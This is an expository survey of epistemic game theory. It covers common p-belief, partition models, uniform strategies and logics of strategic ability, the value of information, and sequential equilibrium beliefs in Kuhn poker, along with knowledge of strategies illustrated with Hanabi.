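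If losing one message in a thousand can change the outcome this much, we need another measure of how close two models of knowledge are. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati, 2025) compares two existing measures, both of which replace common knowledge with *common p-belief*. A player p-believes an event E when E has probability at least p given the player's cell. E is common p-belief when everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

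In the electronic mail game, "the game is Y" is not common p-belief at any state for any p of 1/2 or more. Player 2 does not p-believe it if she has sent no messages, and in every later cell the earlier of the two states has probability greater than 1/2. The failure therefore extends from each cell to the next by induction, as the choice of x does.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave the first of the two answers in 1996. They fixed the states and a common prior and compared different partitions. Two sets of partitions are within ε of each other when two conditions hold with probability at least 1 − ε. First, each player's cell in one set matches their cell in the other, except for a share of at most ε of either cell. Second, this near-match is common (1 − ε)-belief under either set of partitions.

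For example, suppose there are two states, one with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. In one model no player can tell them apart, and in the other every player can. At the likely state, each player's cells in the two models differ only by the unlikely state, so they nearly match. Players who can tell the states apart know this at the likely state, and the others give it probability 1 − ε. The two models are therefore within ε of each other.

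Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris took the other approach in 1998, fixing the players' types and comparing priors. They conjectured that the two notions of closeness agree once the cells have suitable type labels, and Kambhampati proves it. For any ε below 1/2, if two sets of partitions are within ε of each other, we can label their cells so that the resulting priors are also within ε of each other. Conversely, if some labelling gives priors within ε of each other, the partitions are within (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of players.

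Models that are close in this sense give close payoffs in every game whose payoffs are bounded. Any looser notion of closeness would allow payoffs to jump in some game. But this holds only for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by choosing differently, given what they have seen. Kambhampati cites a 2022 result by Fabien Gensbittel, Marcin Peski and Jérôme Renault that if players must optimise exactly, no model counts as close to any other.

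### Whether the players know each other's partitions

In all these calculations, each player reasons with the other's cells. When player 1 holds the queen, he knows that player 2 knows who has the higher card, and it seems he could know this only if he knew her partition. At the next level, she would have to know that he knows her partition, and so on, until the partitions were common knowledge.

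Aumann argued in 1976 that we lose no generality by assuming that players know each other's partitions. A full description of a state includes how each player gets their information, so a player who is unsure of another's partition is unsure of the state, and the modeller can split that state in two. The twelve-state version of Kuhn poker models player 1's doubt about whether player 2 has peeked by splitting each of the six deals into two states.

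The twelve-state model also treats its partitions as common knowledge, so it is common knowledge that player 1 considers a peek possible. If player 2 might believe that player 1 doesn't suspect her, we need more states, and still more to represent player 1's doubts about what she believes. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, objects that we may have to keep adding states indefinitely. Even with two players and a single yes-or-no fact, a set of states that covers every such doubt has as many members as there are real numbers.

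Aumann's later answer, in *Interactive epistemology I*, is to build the states out of sentences. Each state is a complete and consistent list of sentences about the facts and about who knows what, and two states are in the same cell of player i's partition when i knows the same sentences in both. Knowing another player's operator then only means understanding what "i knows that it will snow" means, which anyone who uses the language does. Moscati replies that this is too weak to be useful in a game. To predict what an opponent will do, I need to know whether she knows that it will snow, and I can understand the phrase without knowing that.

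Heifetz (1999) argues in *How canonical is the canonical model?* that the players' understanding of the sentences does not determine the partitions. He describes states in which each player has an infinite string of 0s and 1s. A player's first digit is 1 if they know whether some fact holds, and each later digit is 1 if they know the other player's previous digit. A sentence with n layers of "knows" depends only on the fact and the first n digits of each string. If one player learns whether the other's unseen digits eventually stop changing, this new information splits that player's cell. It changes the truth of no sentence, because no finite stretch of digits determines whether the digits eventually stop changing.

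Heifetz proves that there are as many different pairs of partitions that fit the same sentences as there are sets of real numbers. Aumann's partitions are the coarsest that fit, and it is a substantive assumption that the players have them. This problem does not arise when ordinary probability distributions replace the partitions, because beliefs about the finite levels then determine beliefs about the infinite string.

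Moscati nonetheless agrees with Aumann that common knowledge of the partitions is no extra assumption, but for a different reason. Suppose a variable v takes a value from 1 to 6. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Bob knows that v is at most 4 exactly when v is 1, 2 or 3. So "Bob knows that v is at most 4" and "v is at most 3" are the same set of states, and the knowledge operator must treat them the same way. When v is 1, Ann knows that it is at most 3, and therefore knows that Bob knows it is at most 4, without any further assumption about what she knows of Bob. Moscati admits that this is unrealistic, since a real Ann could know that v is at most 3 and have no idea that Bob knows it is at most 4.

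Moscati and Heifetz answer different questions. Moscati is right that once a modeller has written down the states and everyone's cells, every statement about who knows what follows. Heifetz's result concerns the earlier choice of those cells, which the sentences do not determine. That choice is easy to defend in a card game, because the players learn the rules together and the rules specify who sees which card. It is harder to defend for traders in a market, who may have sources of information that their rivals have never heard of.

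## Strategies that must treat indistinguishable histories alike

A plan for playing a game assigns an action to every history at which the player moves. In Kuhn poker, player 1 moves at twelve histories and has two actions at each, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 such plans. In some of them, he calls a bet when the deal is QJ and folds when it is QK. This would serve him well, but he cannot do it because he cannot tell the two deals apart.

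A plan σ for player i is a *uniform strategy* when σ(h) = σ(g) for any two histories h and g at which i moves and h ~_i g. It therefore picks the same action at every history in an information set. Strategies must be uniform because a player can base a choice only on what they have seen and heard, which is the same at h and g. If a player could reliably act one way at h and another way at g, they could tell the two apart, and the modeller would have been wrong to relate them.

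Player 1 has six information sets, so only 2⁶ = 64 of his 4,096 plans are uniform. Van Benthem notes that game theorists count only uniform plans as strategies in a game of imperfect information. He also keeps the wider notion, and compares the difference to the one between constructive proofs, which produce an example, and non-constructive proofs, which may show only that an example exists.

In finite games, the uniform strategies are exactly those that a player can write as a "knowledge program". Van Benthem and Liu (2004) use this term in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games* for instructions whose conditions the player always knows to be true or knows to be false, such as "if I hold the king, bet; otherwise check". A player knows the same things throughout an information set, so an action that depends only on what the player knows cannot vary within the set. Conversely, players always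 know which information set they are in, so they can write any uniform strategy as a list with one instruction for each set. Player 1 cannot use the instruction "call if player 2 has the jack" when he holds the queen, because he does not know whether she has it.

### A game that neither side can be sure of winning

In the envelope game, the second player, E, wins by answering c with a, or d with b. She has four plans.

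| E's plan | Uniform? | If A chose c | If A chose d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a after c, b after d | No | E wins | E wins |
| b after c, a after d | No | A wins | A wins |
| a after both | Yes | E wins | A wins |
| b after both | Yes | A wins | E wins |

Only the plan in the top row always wins, and E cannot follow it without opening the envelope. Each of her uniform strategies loses to one of A's choices. A has no guaranteed win either, since c loses to "a after both" and d loses to "b after both". Either player can guarantee an even chance of winning by tossing a coin.

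This cannot happen in a finite game with perfect information in which one of two players must win, because one of them can always force a win. To prove this, we label every history with a player's name, working backwards from the end. A terminal history gets the name of the winner. An earlier history gets the name of the player to move if at least one move leads to a history with that name. Otherwise it gets the opponent's name, because every move leads to a history with that name. The player whose name is on the root can win by always moving to a history with the same label.

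In the postcard version, c gets E's name because she can answer a, and d gets it because she can answer b. Both moves from the root lead to histories with her name, so the root gets it as well. The procedure gives the same labels in the envelope version, but there they do not mean that E can force a win. The labels depend on her answering a at c and b at d, and a uniform strategy must give the same answer at both. Working backwards misses this requirement because it finds a good move at each history separately.

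Van Benthem describes what each player can achieve in terms of *powers*. A set of outcomes is a power of a player if one of that player's strategies guarantees that play ends in the set. With the postcard, E's four strategies give her the powers {ca, da}, {ca, db}, {cb, da} and {cb, db}. With the envelope, she keeps only {ca, da} and {cb, db}. A's powers are {ca, cb} and {da, db} in both versions, so E's loss gives him no new powers.

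A game is *determined* when, for any set of outcomes, either one player can force play into the set or the other can keep play out of it. The envelope game is not determined, because A cannot force play into {cb, da}, the outcomes where A wins, and the other player cannot keep play out of it. Games of imperfect information still satisfy two other conditions. Any set that contains one of a player's powers is also a power of that player, and each power of one player overlaps each power of the other, since otherwise the two could force contradictory outcomes. Van Benthem proves that there are no other general restrictions, since any two finite families of sets that satisfy these conditions are the players' powers in some two-move game of imperfect information. With perfect information, the families must also satisfy determinacy.

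### Knowing that some action wins, and knowing which

After A has moved, E knows that one of her two answers wins, but not which one. To express this with her knowledge operator K_E, let W_a be the event that answering a would win, which is {c}, and let W_b be the event that answering b would win, which is {d}. Then

K_E(W_a ∪ W_b) = {c, d}

K_E W_a ∪ K_E W_b = ∅

Her cell {c, d} lies inside W_a ∪ W_b, so at both histories she knows that some answer wins. But the cell lies inside neither W_a nor W_b, so she does not know which answer wins. In the postcard version, both lines equal {c, d}.

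Van Benthem writes the same statements as formulas. If p means that E has won, then ⟨a⟩p means that she can win by playing a. The formula K_E(⟨a⟩p ∨ ⟨b⟩p) is true at c and d, while K_E⟨a⟩p ∨ K_E⟨b⟩p is false at both. The formula [c ∪ d]⟨a ∪ b⟩p, which is only about moves, means that whether A plays c or d, E can then win by playing a or b. It is true in both the envelope and postcard versions, so we cannot express the difference between them without a knowledge operator such as K_E.

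Philosophers distinguish knowing that some answer wins (knowledge *de dicto*) from knowing of a particular answer that it wins (knowledge *de re*). E has de dicto knowledge when, for every history in her cell, there is an action that wins there. She has de re knowledge when there is one action that wins at every history in her cell, so the two definitions differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". De re knowledge implies de dicto knowledge, but the reverse fails whenever different histories in a cell require different actions.

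### Logics of strategic ability

Computer scientists encountered this distinction while developing logics to describe what the parts of a system can achieve. In 1997 Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman proposed Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), in which the formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F means that player i has a strategy that brings about F whatever the other players do. ATL assumes perfect information. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge later added knowledge operators, but non-uniform plans still counted as strategies.

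In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem with a story adapted from Schobbens. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and leaves. A robber who has not seen the code then types a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks him in the vault. He cannot tell the two codes apart, but "type 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1" counts as a strategy, so ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩open is true before the banker sets the code. The robber also knows this. Adding a knowledge operator in front does not help, because the formula inside still counts strategies that the robber cannot follow.

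Restricting the formula to uniform strategies is only a partial solution. Suppose the banker has set the code to 0 and the robber is standing at the safe. The strategy "type 0 whatever the code" is uniform and opens the safe, but the robber does not know that it will, because he cannot rule out that the code is 1. He knows that either this strategy or "type 1 whatever the code" will work, but not which one to use.

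Two logics from 2004 therefore require more. In Schobbens's ATL_ir, a player can achieve F at h only if a single uniform strategy achieves it from every history in [h]_i. The subscript stands for imperfect information and imperfect recall. The robber does not meet this condition. Jamroga and van der Hoek's ATOL lets us specify who must be able to identify the winning strategy, and they need not be the people who carry it out. For example, a company may be able to carry out a production plan that only its consultants could have devised.

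Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four degrees of ability, each of which implies those below it. Each example in the table has the ability in its own row but none of those above.

| Ability of player i at history h | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how to win | One uniform strategy wins from every history in [h]_i | Player 1 has the king and faces a bet |
| Knows that a win is available | From every history in [h]_i, some uniform strategy wins | E, after A has moved |
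| Has a winning strategy | Some uniform strategy wins from h | Player 1 has the queen and faces a bet, and the deal is QJ |
| Might happen to win | Some plan wins from h, but it may not be uniform | E, before A has moved |

In the example with the queen, calling wins at QJ, but player 1 does not know this. He does not even know that he has a winning move, because he cannot distinguish QJ from QK, where he loses whether he calls or folds.

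The two examples with E together show that she has no uniform winning strategy before A moves but has one afterwards. She then also knows that she has one, although she has learned nothing about the letter in the envelope. Jamroga and Ågotnes observe the same thing about the robber, who acquires a winning strategy by waiting for the banker to set the code. Whether a player has a winning strategy depends only on what the strategy does from the actual history, and A's move has by then settled which history that is. E still does not know how to win, just as she did not before A's move.

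Van Benthem had already raised this issue in its simplest form. Suppose the game is over and the player has won, but cannot tell this history from another terminal one in which they have lost. The player can force a win by doing nothing if we count only the actual history, but not if we also count the other. Van Benthem counts every history the player cannot rule out, so that a player who can force a result also knows that it will come about.

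Groups need more than this, because each member may know a winning joint strategy without knowing that the others know it too. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe two robots that each hold one card from an ace, a king and a queen, and that win together if robot 1's card beats robot 2's. Robot 1 may swap its card for the one left over. At the same time, robot 2 may change the ranking so that the queen beats the ace, while the ace still beats the king and the king beats the queen. Suppose robot 1 has the ace and robot 2 the queen. They win if neither changes anything, and both know this, because the same choices also win in every other deal that either considers possible.

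However, it is not common knowledge that this strategy wins. The deals form a ring, as in Kuhn poker, so a chain of deals, each indistinguishable from the next to one of the robots, leads to deals where robot 1 has the queen. With the queen, robot 1 would have to swap if robot 2 had the king but keep its card if robot 2 had the ace, and it cannot tell these deals apart. If the robots must coordinate without talking, it matters whether we require each of them to know that the strategy wins or require this to be common knowledge.

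Finding a single strategy that works from every history in a set is also computationally hard. In plain ATL, a program can find a strategy by working backwards through the model in time proportional to the model's size, much as in the labelling proof for games with perfect information. For ATL_ir and ATOL, Jamroga and Ågotnes report that no program can do this in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Players may also know each other's strategies. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, give an example in which a player is about to make either p or q true. An onlooker knows that one of them will be true next, but knows which only if she knows the player's strategy. Similarly, E could win every time without opening the envelope if she knew A's strategy.

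### What a finer partition is worth

Refining a partition can add uniform strategies but never removes any, because a strategy that picks a single action throughout each cell also does so throughout the smaller cells inside it. If the dealer in Kuhn poker shows player 1 both cards, all 4,096 of his strategies become uniform. If player 2 is not allowed to look at her own card, she has only four uniform strategies, down from 64.

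Gossner (2010) proves a converse in *Ability and knowledge*. If two games differ only in that some players have more strategies in one than in the other, we can always interpret them as a single situation in which those players have more information in one case than in the other.

Having more strategies cannot hurt someone making a decision alone, because she can still choose any of the old ones. Suppose a card is red or black with equal chance, and a person gets 6 for guessing its colour correctly. Without seeing the card, she must name the same colour in both cases, so she expects 3. Seeing the card adds the strategy of naming its actual colour, which gets her 6. In 1953 David Blackwell extended this comparison to noisy signals, which need not correspond to partitions. For problems with finitely many possibilities, he showed that one source of information is at least as good as another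 in every decision exactly when someone with the first could imitate the second by adding noise.

In a game, a player can be worse off with more information, because the other players may respond to it. Suppose the card is again red or black with equal chance. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

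First suppose that neither player has seen the card. If player 2 repeats player 1's guess, she gets 2. If she contradicts him, she gets 6 half the time, or 3 on average, so she contradicts him. Player 1 is then right half the time, so he also averages 3.

Now suppose player 1 sees the card before he guesses, and player 2, who has not seen it, knows that he has. If he names the true colour, he gets 6 if she contradicts him and 2 if she agrees. If he names the false colour, he gets 2 or nothing. Naming the true colour is therefore never worse for him, and it is strictly better if there is any chance that she will contradict him. If he always names the true colour, she should repeat it. In every equilibrium she does so, and each player gets 2.

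Both players are worse off because player 1 has seen the card, which removes player 2's reason to disagree with him. Their payoffs total 6 when they name different colours but only 4 when they name the same one. Player 1 could still ignore what he saw and guess at random, but this would not restore his average of 3 as long as player 2 expects his guess to be right and repeats it.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, use a version of this game in which both players see the card, which also gives each of them 2. They credit it to Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*. Shmuel Zamir, who co-wrote that paper, had worked on related questions for over a decade. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, consider an outsider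 who knows something relevant to a game and decides what to tell the players. They measure the value of this information by the outcomes the outsider can bring about as the only equilibrium. In the card game, an outsider could bring about payoffs of 2 each by openly showing player 1 the card.

This result depends on player 1 seeing the card openly. If he sees it in secret, player 2 will still contradict him, so he gets 6 and she gets nothing. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that we should compare the situations with and without the information within one larger game, not as equilibria of two separate games. He shows that in such a game a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information becomes finer.

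We can build such a game by supposing that player 1 may have peeked and that player 2 cannot tell whether he has. We assume that he names the true colour if he has peeked and a random one if he has not. If the chance of a peek is one in five, contradicting him gives her 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, more than the 2 she gets by repeating his guess. She therefore contradicts him, and he gets 6 if he has peeked and an average of 3 if he has not. If the chance is one in two, contradicting him gives her only 1.5 on average, so she repeats his guess and he gets 2 either way. In both cases he does at least as well with the peek as without it, because her strategy is the same whether or not he has peeked. He loses money when she grows more suspicious, which is a change in her information and not in his.

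Neyman's result is consistent with the original example. When someone shows player 1 the card in front of player 2, player 2's information also changes, and player 1 may reasonably prefer not to look. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody. They conclude that the effect depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge.

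In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, information cannot hurt the player who receives it, provided that the players start from common beliefs. Each strategy guarantees a player some average payoff however the opponent plays, and the player can choose the strategy with the highest guarantee. A finer partition adds strategies and removes none, so the highest guarantee cannot fall. If there are finitely many strategies and players can randomise, this guarantee is also the player's equilibrium payoff. The dealer in Kuhn poker therefore cannot harm player 1 by openly showing him both cards.

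In the card game, player 1 can guarantee himself a payoff of 2 whether or not he has seen the card. When neither player has seen it, he expects 3, but only because player 2 benefits from contradicting him. If he has seen the card, her best choice changes and his expected payoff falls to 2.

More information also cannot hurt anyone in some games that are not zero-sum. Bassan and colleagues consider games in which, given enough information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium payoff, and that no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same payoff. The card game is not in this class, because each player's best result is 6, and one can get it only when the other gets nothing.

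## Degrees of belief, and what an opponent's strategy reveals

In the guessing game above, player 2 should contradict player 1's guess if there is a one in five chance that he has peeked, and repeat it if the chance is one in two. Her cells are the same in both cases. An equivalence relation specifies which histories a player cannot rule out, but to choose well she also needs to know how likely each one is.

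Game theorists therefore add a *belief system*, which gives a probability μ(h) to each history h in an information set I, so that the probabilities within each set add up to 1. Let r(h) be the probability that chance and the players' strategies together lead to h, and let r(I) be the sum of these probabilities over all the histories in I. Bayes' rule then gives

μ(h) = r(h) / r(I)

whenever r(I) is greater than zero. Strategies may now include random choices, such as betting one time in three, as long as the probabilities are the same throughout an information set.

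### The odds behind a bet in Kuhn poker

An *equilibrium* consists of one strategy for each player, such that no player could do better on average by changing only their own. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn found every equilibrium of his game. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy, but player 1 has one for each number x from 0 to 1/3.

| Situation | Holding J | Holding Q | Holding K |
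|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening: chance of a bet | x | 0 | 3x |
| Player 1, after check, bet: chance of a call | 0 | x + 1/3 | 1 |
| Player 2, after check: chance of a bet | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2, after bet: chance of a call | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. Player 2's information set contains two histories, JQ followed by a bet and KQ followed by a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the first history has probability x/6 and the second 3x/6. If x is greater than 0, she assigns probability 1/4 to player 1 having the jack. Both deals are still possible after the bet, but the odds on the king have moved from even to 3 to 1.

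At these odds she is indifferent about calling. If she folds, she loses 1. If she calls, she wins 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 2 with probability 3/4, so she also loses 1 on average. She is therefore willing to call one time in three, and this rate makes player 1 indifferent about bluffing with the jack. If he checks, he always loses 1. If he bets against the queen, he wins 1 two times in three and loses 2 otherwise, which averages to 0. If he bets against the king, he loses 2. The two cards are equally likely, so betting also loses 1 on average.

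The odds depend on player 1's strategy as well as the rules, but player 2's information set is the same whatever his strategy. If he bluffed with the jack half as often as he bet with the king, she would believe with probability 1/3 that he held the jack. Calling would then lose only 2/3 on average, and she would always call. If he bluffed less than a third as often as he bet with the king, she would always fold.

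*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker* (Loriente and Diez, 2023) derives the beliefs at every information set. For x = 1/6, its formulas give the following probabilities for the opponent's card.

| Whose turn, and when | Holding J | Holding Q | Holding K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, after check, bet | Q 0, K 1 | J 1/4, K 3/4 | J 1, Q 0 |
| Player 2, after check | Q 2/3, K 1/3 | J 5/8, K 3/8 | J 5/11, Q 6/11 |
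| Player 2, after bet | Q 0, K 1 | J 1/4, K 3/4 | J 1, Q 0 |

A check is mild evidence of a weak card, because player 1 sometimes bets with the king. A bet is much more informative, because neither player ever bets first with the queen. A player who faces a bet while holding the jack or the king can therefore be certain of the opponent's card.

Player 1 averages −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, so he loses 1/18 per game on average. Kuhn attributes this loss to player 1 having to take the initiative, while Loriente and Diez attribute it to player 2's chance to learn from player 1's move.

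### Beliefs about moves that should never happen

When x = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for player 2's beliefs after one. Her response to a bet still matters, because if she called with the queen less than one time in three, player 1 would gain by bluffing with the jack, and if she called more often, he would gain by betting with the king. She must therefore call exactly one time in three. She is willing to do that only if she gives the jack a probability of 1/4, so the equilibrium depends on what she would believe after a bet that player 1 never makes.

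Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs part of the solution of a game. Their solution is an *assessment*, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief system covering every information set, including those the strategies never reach. An assessment is a *sequential equilibrium* if it meets two conditions.

The first is *sequential rationality*, which requires a player's strategy at every information set to be the best one for the rest of the game, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. This rules out empty threats. Suppose that in the envelope game A may pay the second player 1/2 to call the game off, and that she may tear up any envelope she receives, in which case each of them loses 2. If she plans to tear it up, A does best to pay, and as long as A pays, she loses nothing by her plan because she never has to carry it out.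 This is therefore an equilibrium. But if an envelope did arrive, she would lose 2 by tearing it up and at most 1 by answering a. No belief about the letter makes tearing it up her best choice, so the equilibrium is not sequential.

The second condition is *consistency*. We replace the players' strategies with slightly different ones that give every action a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The original beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of the resulting beliefs as the altered strategies approach the original ones. In Kuhn poker with x = 0, we can suppose player 1 bets by mistake with probability ε when he has the jack and 3ε when he has the king. Player 2's belief in the jack is then 1/4 for every ε, and so also in the limit.

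Player 2 could have any other belief when she holds the queen if the error rates were different, but consistency links her beliefs across the cards she might hold. Let player 1's error rates be ε_J, ε_Q and ε_K. If player 2 holds the queen, the odds of the jack against the king are ε_J to ε_K. These are the odds of the jack against the queen when she holds the king, multiplied by the odds of the queen against the king when she holds the jack. So if she would give even odds in both of those cases, she must also give even odds when she holds the queen, but she needs a belief of 1/4 there. Loriente and Diez use a weaker solution concept without this condition and leave her beliefs with the jack and the king completely free.

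Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always "structurally consistent", meaning that a player who reaches an unexpected information set can explain her beliefs there with a single alternative guess about the opponents' strategies. Player 2 can do this when x = 0 by supposing that player 1 bets with the jack one time in nine and with the king one time in three. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) gives a counterexample to the general claim. It also gives cases where such a guess exists but conflicts with the assumption, implicit in sequential rationality, that opponents will keep to the original equilibrium from then on. These difficulties disappear if players can mix several guesses, but their beliefs may then treat different opponents' strategies as correlated.

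Consistency is also awkward to check, because one must find a suitable sequence of strategies. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, therefore use a weaker condition that Bonanno proposed in 2011. It requires a ranking of all histories by plausibility. An action that the strategy sometimes takes leads to a history that is just as plausible as the one before it, and any other action leads to a less plausible one. Within each information set, the player gives positive probability to the most plausible histories and no others. When x = 0, a history in which player 1 has bet is less plausible than the deal that preceded it. Player 2's belief of 1/4 requires the bet with the jack and the bet with the king to be equally plausible, but the ranking does not determine the exact probability.

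A standard method for solving poker games repeatedly shifts each player's strategy towards actions that would have done better. Konicki and colleagues adapt it to compute beliefs of this kind as well, and prove that the adapted method works for two-player zero-sum games.

### When an inference counts as knowledge

Player 2 can sometimes use player 1's strategy to rule out a history altogether. *From rules to runs* (Li and Wang, 2015) gives an example in which player 1 moves left or right and player 2 then moves without seeing which he chose. Both outcomes that can follow a move to the left are strictly better for player 1 than both that can follow a move to the right. If player 2 knows that player 1 is rational, she can be sure that he moved left, yet her information set still contains both histories. Li and Wang attribute this puzzle to a confusion between the information the rules give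 a player and what the player knows during play.

Kuhn poker has the same puzzle. Suppose x is greater than 0 and player 2 holds the jack and faces a bet. Her cell contains QJ and KJ, each followed by a bet, so she does not know that player 1 has the king. But player 1 never opens with a bet when he has the queen, so if she knows his strategy, she seems to know that he has the king.

Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, distinguish two definitions of knowledge that give different answers here. The *uninformed semantics* is the knowledge operator we have used so far. Under the *informed semantics*, a player first discards from her cell the histories that could not have occurred under the strategies in use:

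[h]_i^σ = {g ∈ [h]_i : g can occur under the strategies σ}

In the example, this set contains only KJ followed by a bet.

Each definition suits some situations. Partners who agree on their strategies before play know each other's strategies, whereas the parts of a distributed computer system often receive only their own. Maubert and Murano report that the logics of strategic ability with knowledge operators use the uninformed semantics. The informed semantics appears, though less obviously, in work on *distributed synthesis*, the search for strategies that make several components with partial information behave together as required.

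The choice of semantics affects what computers can solve. If the required behaviour involves knowledge, then under the informed semantics no program can always determine whether suitable strategies exist, even when the components form a hierarchy in which each observes at least as much as the one below it. Maubert and Murano prove that a program can do this for such hierarchies under the uninformed semantics.

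Under the uninformed semantics, players do not even know their own strategies, since they consider it possible that they have deviated from them. Maubert and Murano credit Puchala with a simple remedy, which is to let players who remember all their observations remember their own actions too. If such a player cannot tell two histories apart, then at each of her earlier turns she had the same information and took the same action in both. A uniform strategy also picks the same action in both, so either both histories fit her strategy or neither does.

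The informed semantics can attribute false knowledge to a player when her opponent departs from his strategy. Suppose player 1 bets with the queen by mistake and player 2 has the jack. The informed set still contains only the history with the king, so she would "know" that he has the king, which is false. If x = 0, no opening bet fits his strategy, so the set is empty after he bets. Every statement holds at every member of an empty set, so she would know every statement, including contradictions. Bayes' rule also divides by zero here because no history fits his strategy.

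So the inference counts as knowledge only if player 2 knows that player 1 is following the strategy. The rules guarantee that she sees her own card and his bet, but they allow him to depart from the equilibrium. If she merely expects him to play it, she has a belief with high probability, or even probability 1, but her cell still contains the queen.

### Strategies as part of the state

The partition model can represent what an opponent's strategy reveals if each state includes the players' strategies. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) takes this approach. Its logic can express "player i knows j's strategy", which is true at a state when j uses the same strategy at every state in i's cell. It can also express what i could deduce from her observations and j's strategy together. For this, we relate two states when i's observations are the same in both and j's strategy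 is the same in both. Each condition is an equivalence relation, so their intersection is one too.

Li and Wang's game then has two states after player 1 moves, one where he has followed a strategy of moving left and one where he has followed a strategy of moving right. Player 2's cell contains both states if she knows nothing about his strategy, but if she knows that he is rational, she can tell them apart, even though she has seen the same thing in both.

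Rationality can be treated as an event. In the models described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory, a player is rational at a state if no other choice would give them a higher expected payoff, given the probabilities they attach to the states in their cell. The knowledge operator can then be applied to this event to express "player 2 knows that player 1 is rational". These models also require a player's strategy to be the same throughout their cell, so that players know their own strategies.

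Modelling a player's doubts about what others know requires extra states, as with the possible peek in Kuhn poker. If Ann and Bob each make a choice and Ann suspects that Bob knows hers, the model needs two states with the same choices, one where Bob knows Ann's choice and one where he doesn't.

### Who knows whose strategy

In the informed semantics, everyone's strategy is common knowledge, while in the uninformed semantics, no player knows anything about the others' strategies. Sierra Miranda and Studer allow anything in between. In their model, a state consists of a strategy for each player, an *information perspective*, and a history. The information perspective is a set of lists of players. The list (Bob, Ann) means that Bob knows Ann's strategy, and (Ann, Bob, Ann) means that Ann knows that Bob knows it. The perspective is truthful if it contains (Bob, Ann) whenever it contains (Ann,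 Bob, Ann), and likewise for all longer lists. Players always know their own strategies and remember everything they have observed.

Ann knows a statement if it holds at every state she considers possible. She considers one state possible from another when four conditions hold.

1. Every player whose strategy she knows has the same strategy in both.
2. Everything she knows about who knows whose strategy is also true in the other state.
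3. She cannot tell the two histories apart.
4. In each state, the history is one that could have occurred under the strategies she knows there.

Sierra Miranda and Studer apply this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build stacks in rising order, starting from 1, and can give each other only a few hints. Suppose Ann moves first, then Bob, then Carol. Ann sees that Bob has a 1 and Carol has a 2. She could tell Bob about his 1, which he would then play, or she could tell Carol about her 2. If she tells Carol, Bob may reason that Ann is unlikely to hint at a 2 that Carol could not play, so he must have the 1 himself. He plays it and Carol plays her 2, so two cards are played after a single hint. Hanabi players call this move a *finesse*.

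The model leaves out the colours of the cards and the exact form of the hints. It starts from two positions, one where Bob has a 1 and one where he does not, which Ann can distinguish and Bob cannot. Ann's strategy is to give Carol the hint if Bob has a 1, and otherwise to tell Bob that he doesn't have a 1. Everybody sees which hint she gives.

If Bob knows this strategy, he can infer from Ann's hint to Carol that he has a 1, because Ann would have done something else if he didn't have one. If he doesn't know the strategy, he can't rule out that she would have given Carol the hint whether or not he had a 1. The history in which he has no 1 then remains possible for him, so he doesn't know that he has one.

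To know in advance that the finesse will work, Ann must know that Bob knows her strategy, so the perspective must contain (Ann, Bob, Ann). If Bob knows her strategy but she doesn't know that he does, he will still work out that he has a 1. She cannot count on it, though, because she considers it possible that the hint will mean nothing to him. Regular partners might acquire the knowledge Ann needs by agreeing on their conventions before the game.

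In the second application, Ann and Bob start with the values 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. They have exchanged their values reliably, so the values are common knowledge. Ann then chooses the smaller value, 0, though she could have chosen the larger one. She does not announce her choice, and Bob cannot see it. Sierra Miranda and Studer count the players as agreeing only if the chosen value is common knowledge between them, and they prove that this holds exactly when Ann's strategy is common knowledge.

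The proof takes one level of knowledge at a time. If Bob doesn't know Ann's strategy, he considers it possible that she chose 1. If he knows it but she doesn't know that he does, she considers it possible that he is unsure of her choice, and so on. Each level of knowledge about the value requires the same level of knowledge about the strategy, so if even one list is missing, however long, the value is not common knowledge. Conversely, if every such list is present, Ann has the same strategy at every reachable state, so she has chosen 0 at all of them.

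The result depends on Ann's silence, because a public announcement would also make the value common knowledge. It also depends on a strict notion of agreement. If Ann and Bob only had to end up with the same value, Bob could choose 0 as soon as he knew Ann's strategy, even if she didn't know that he knew it.

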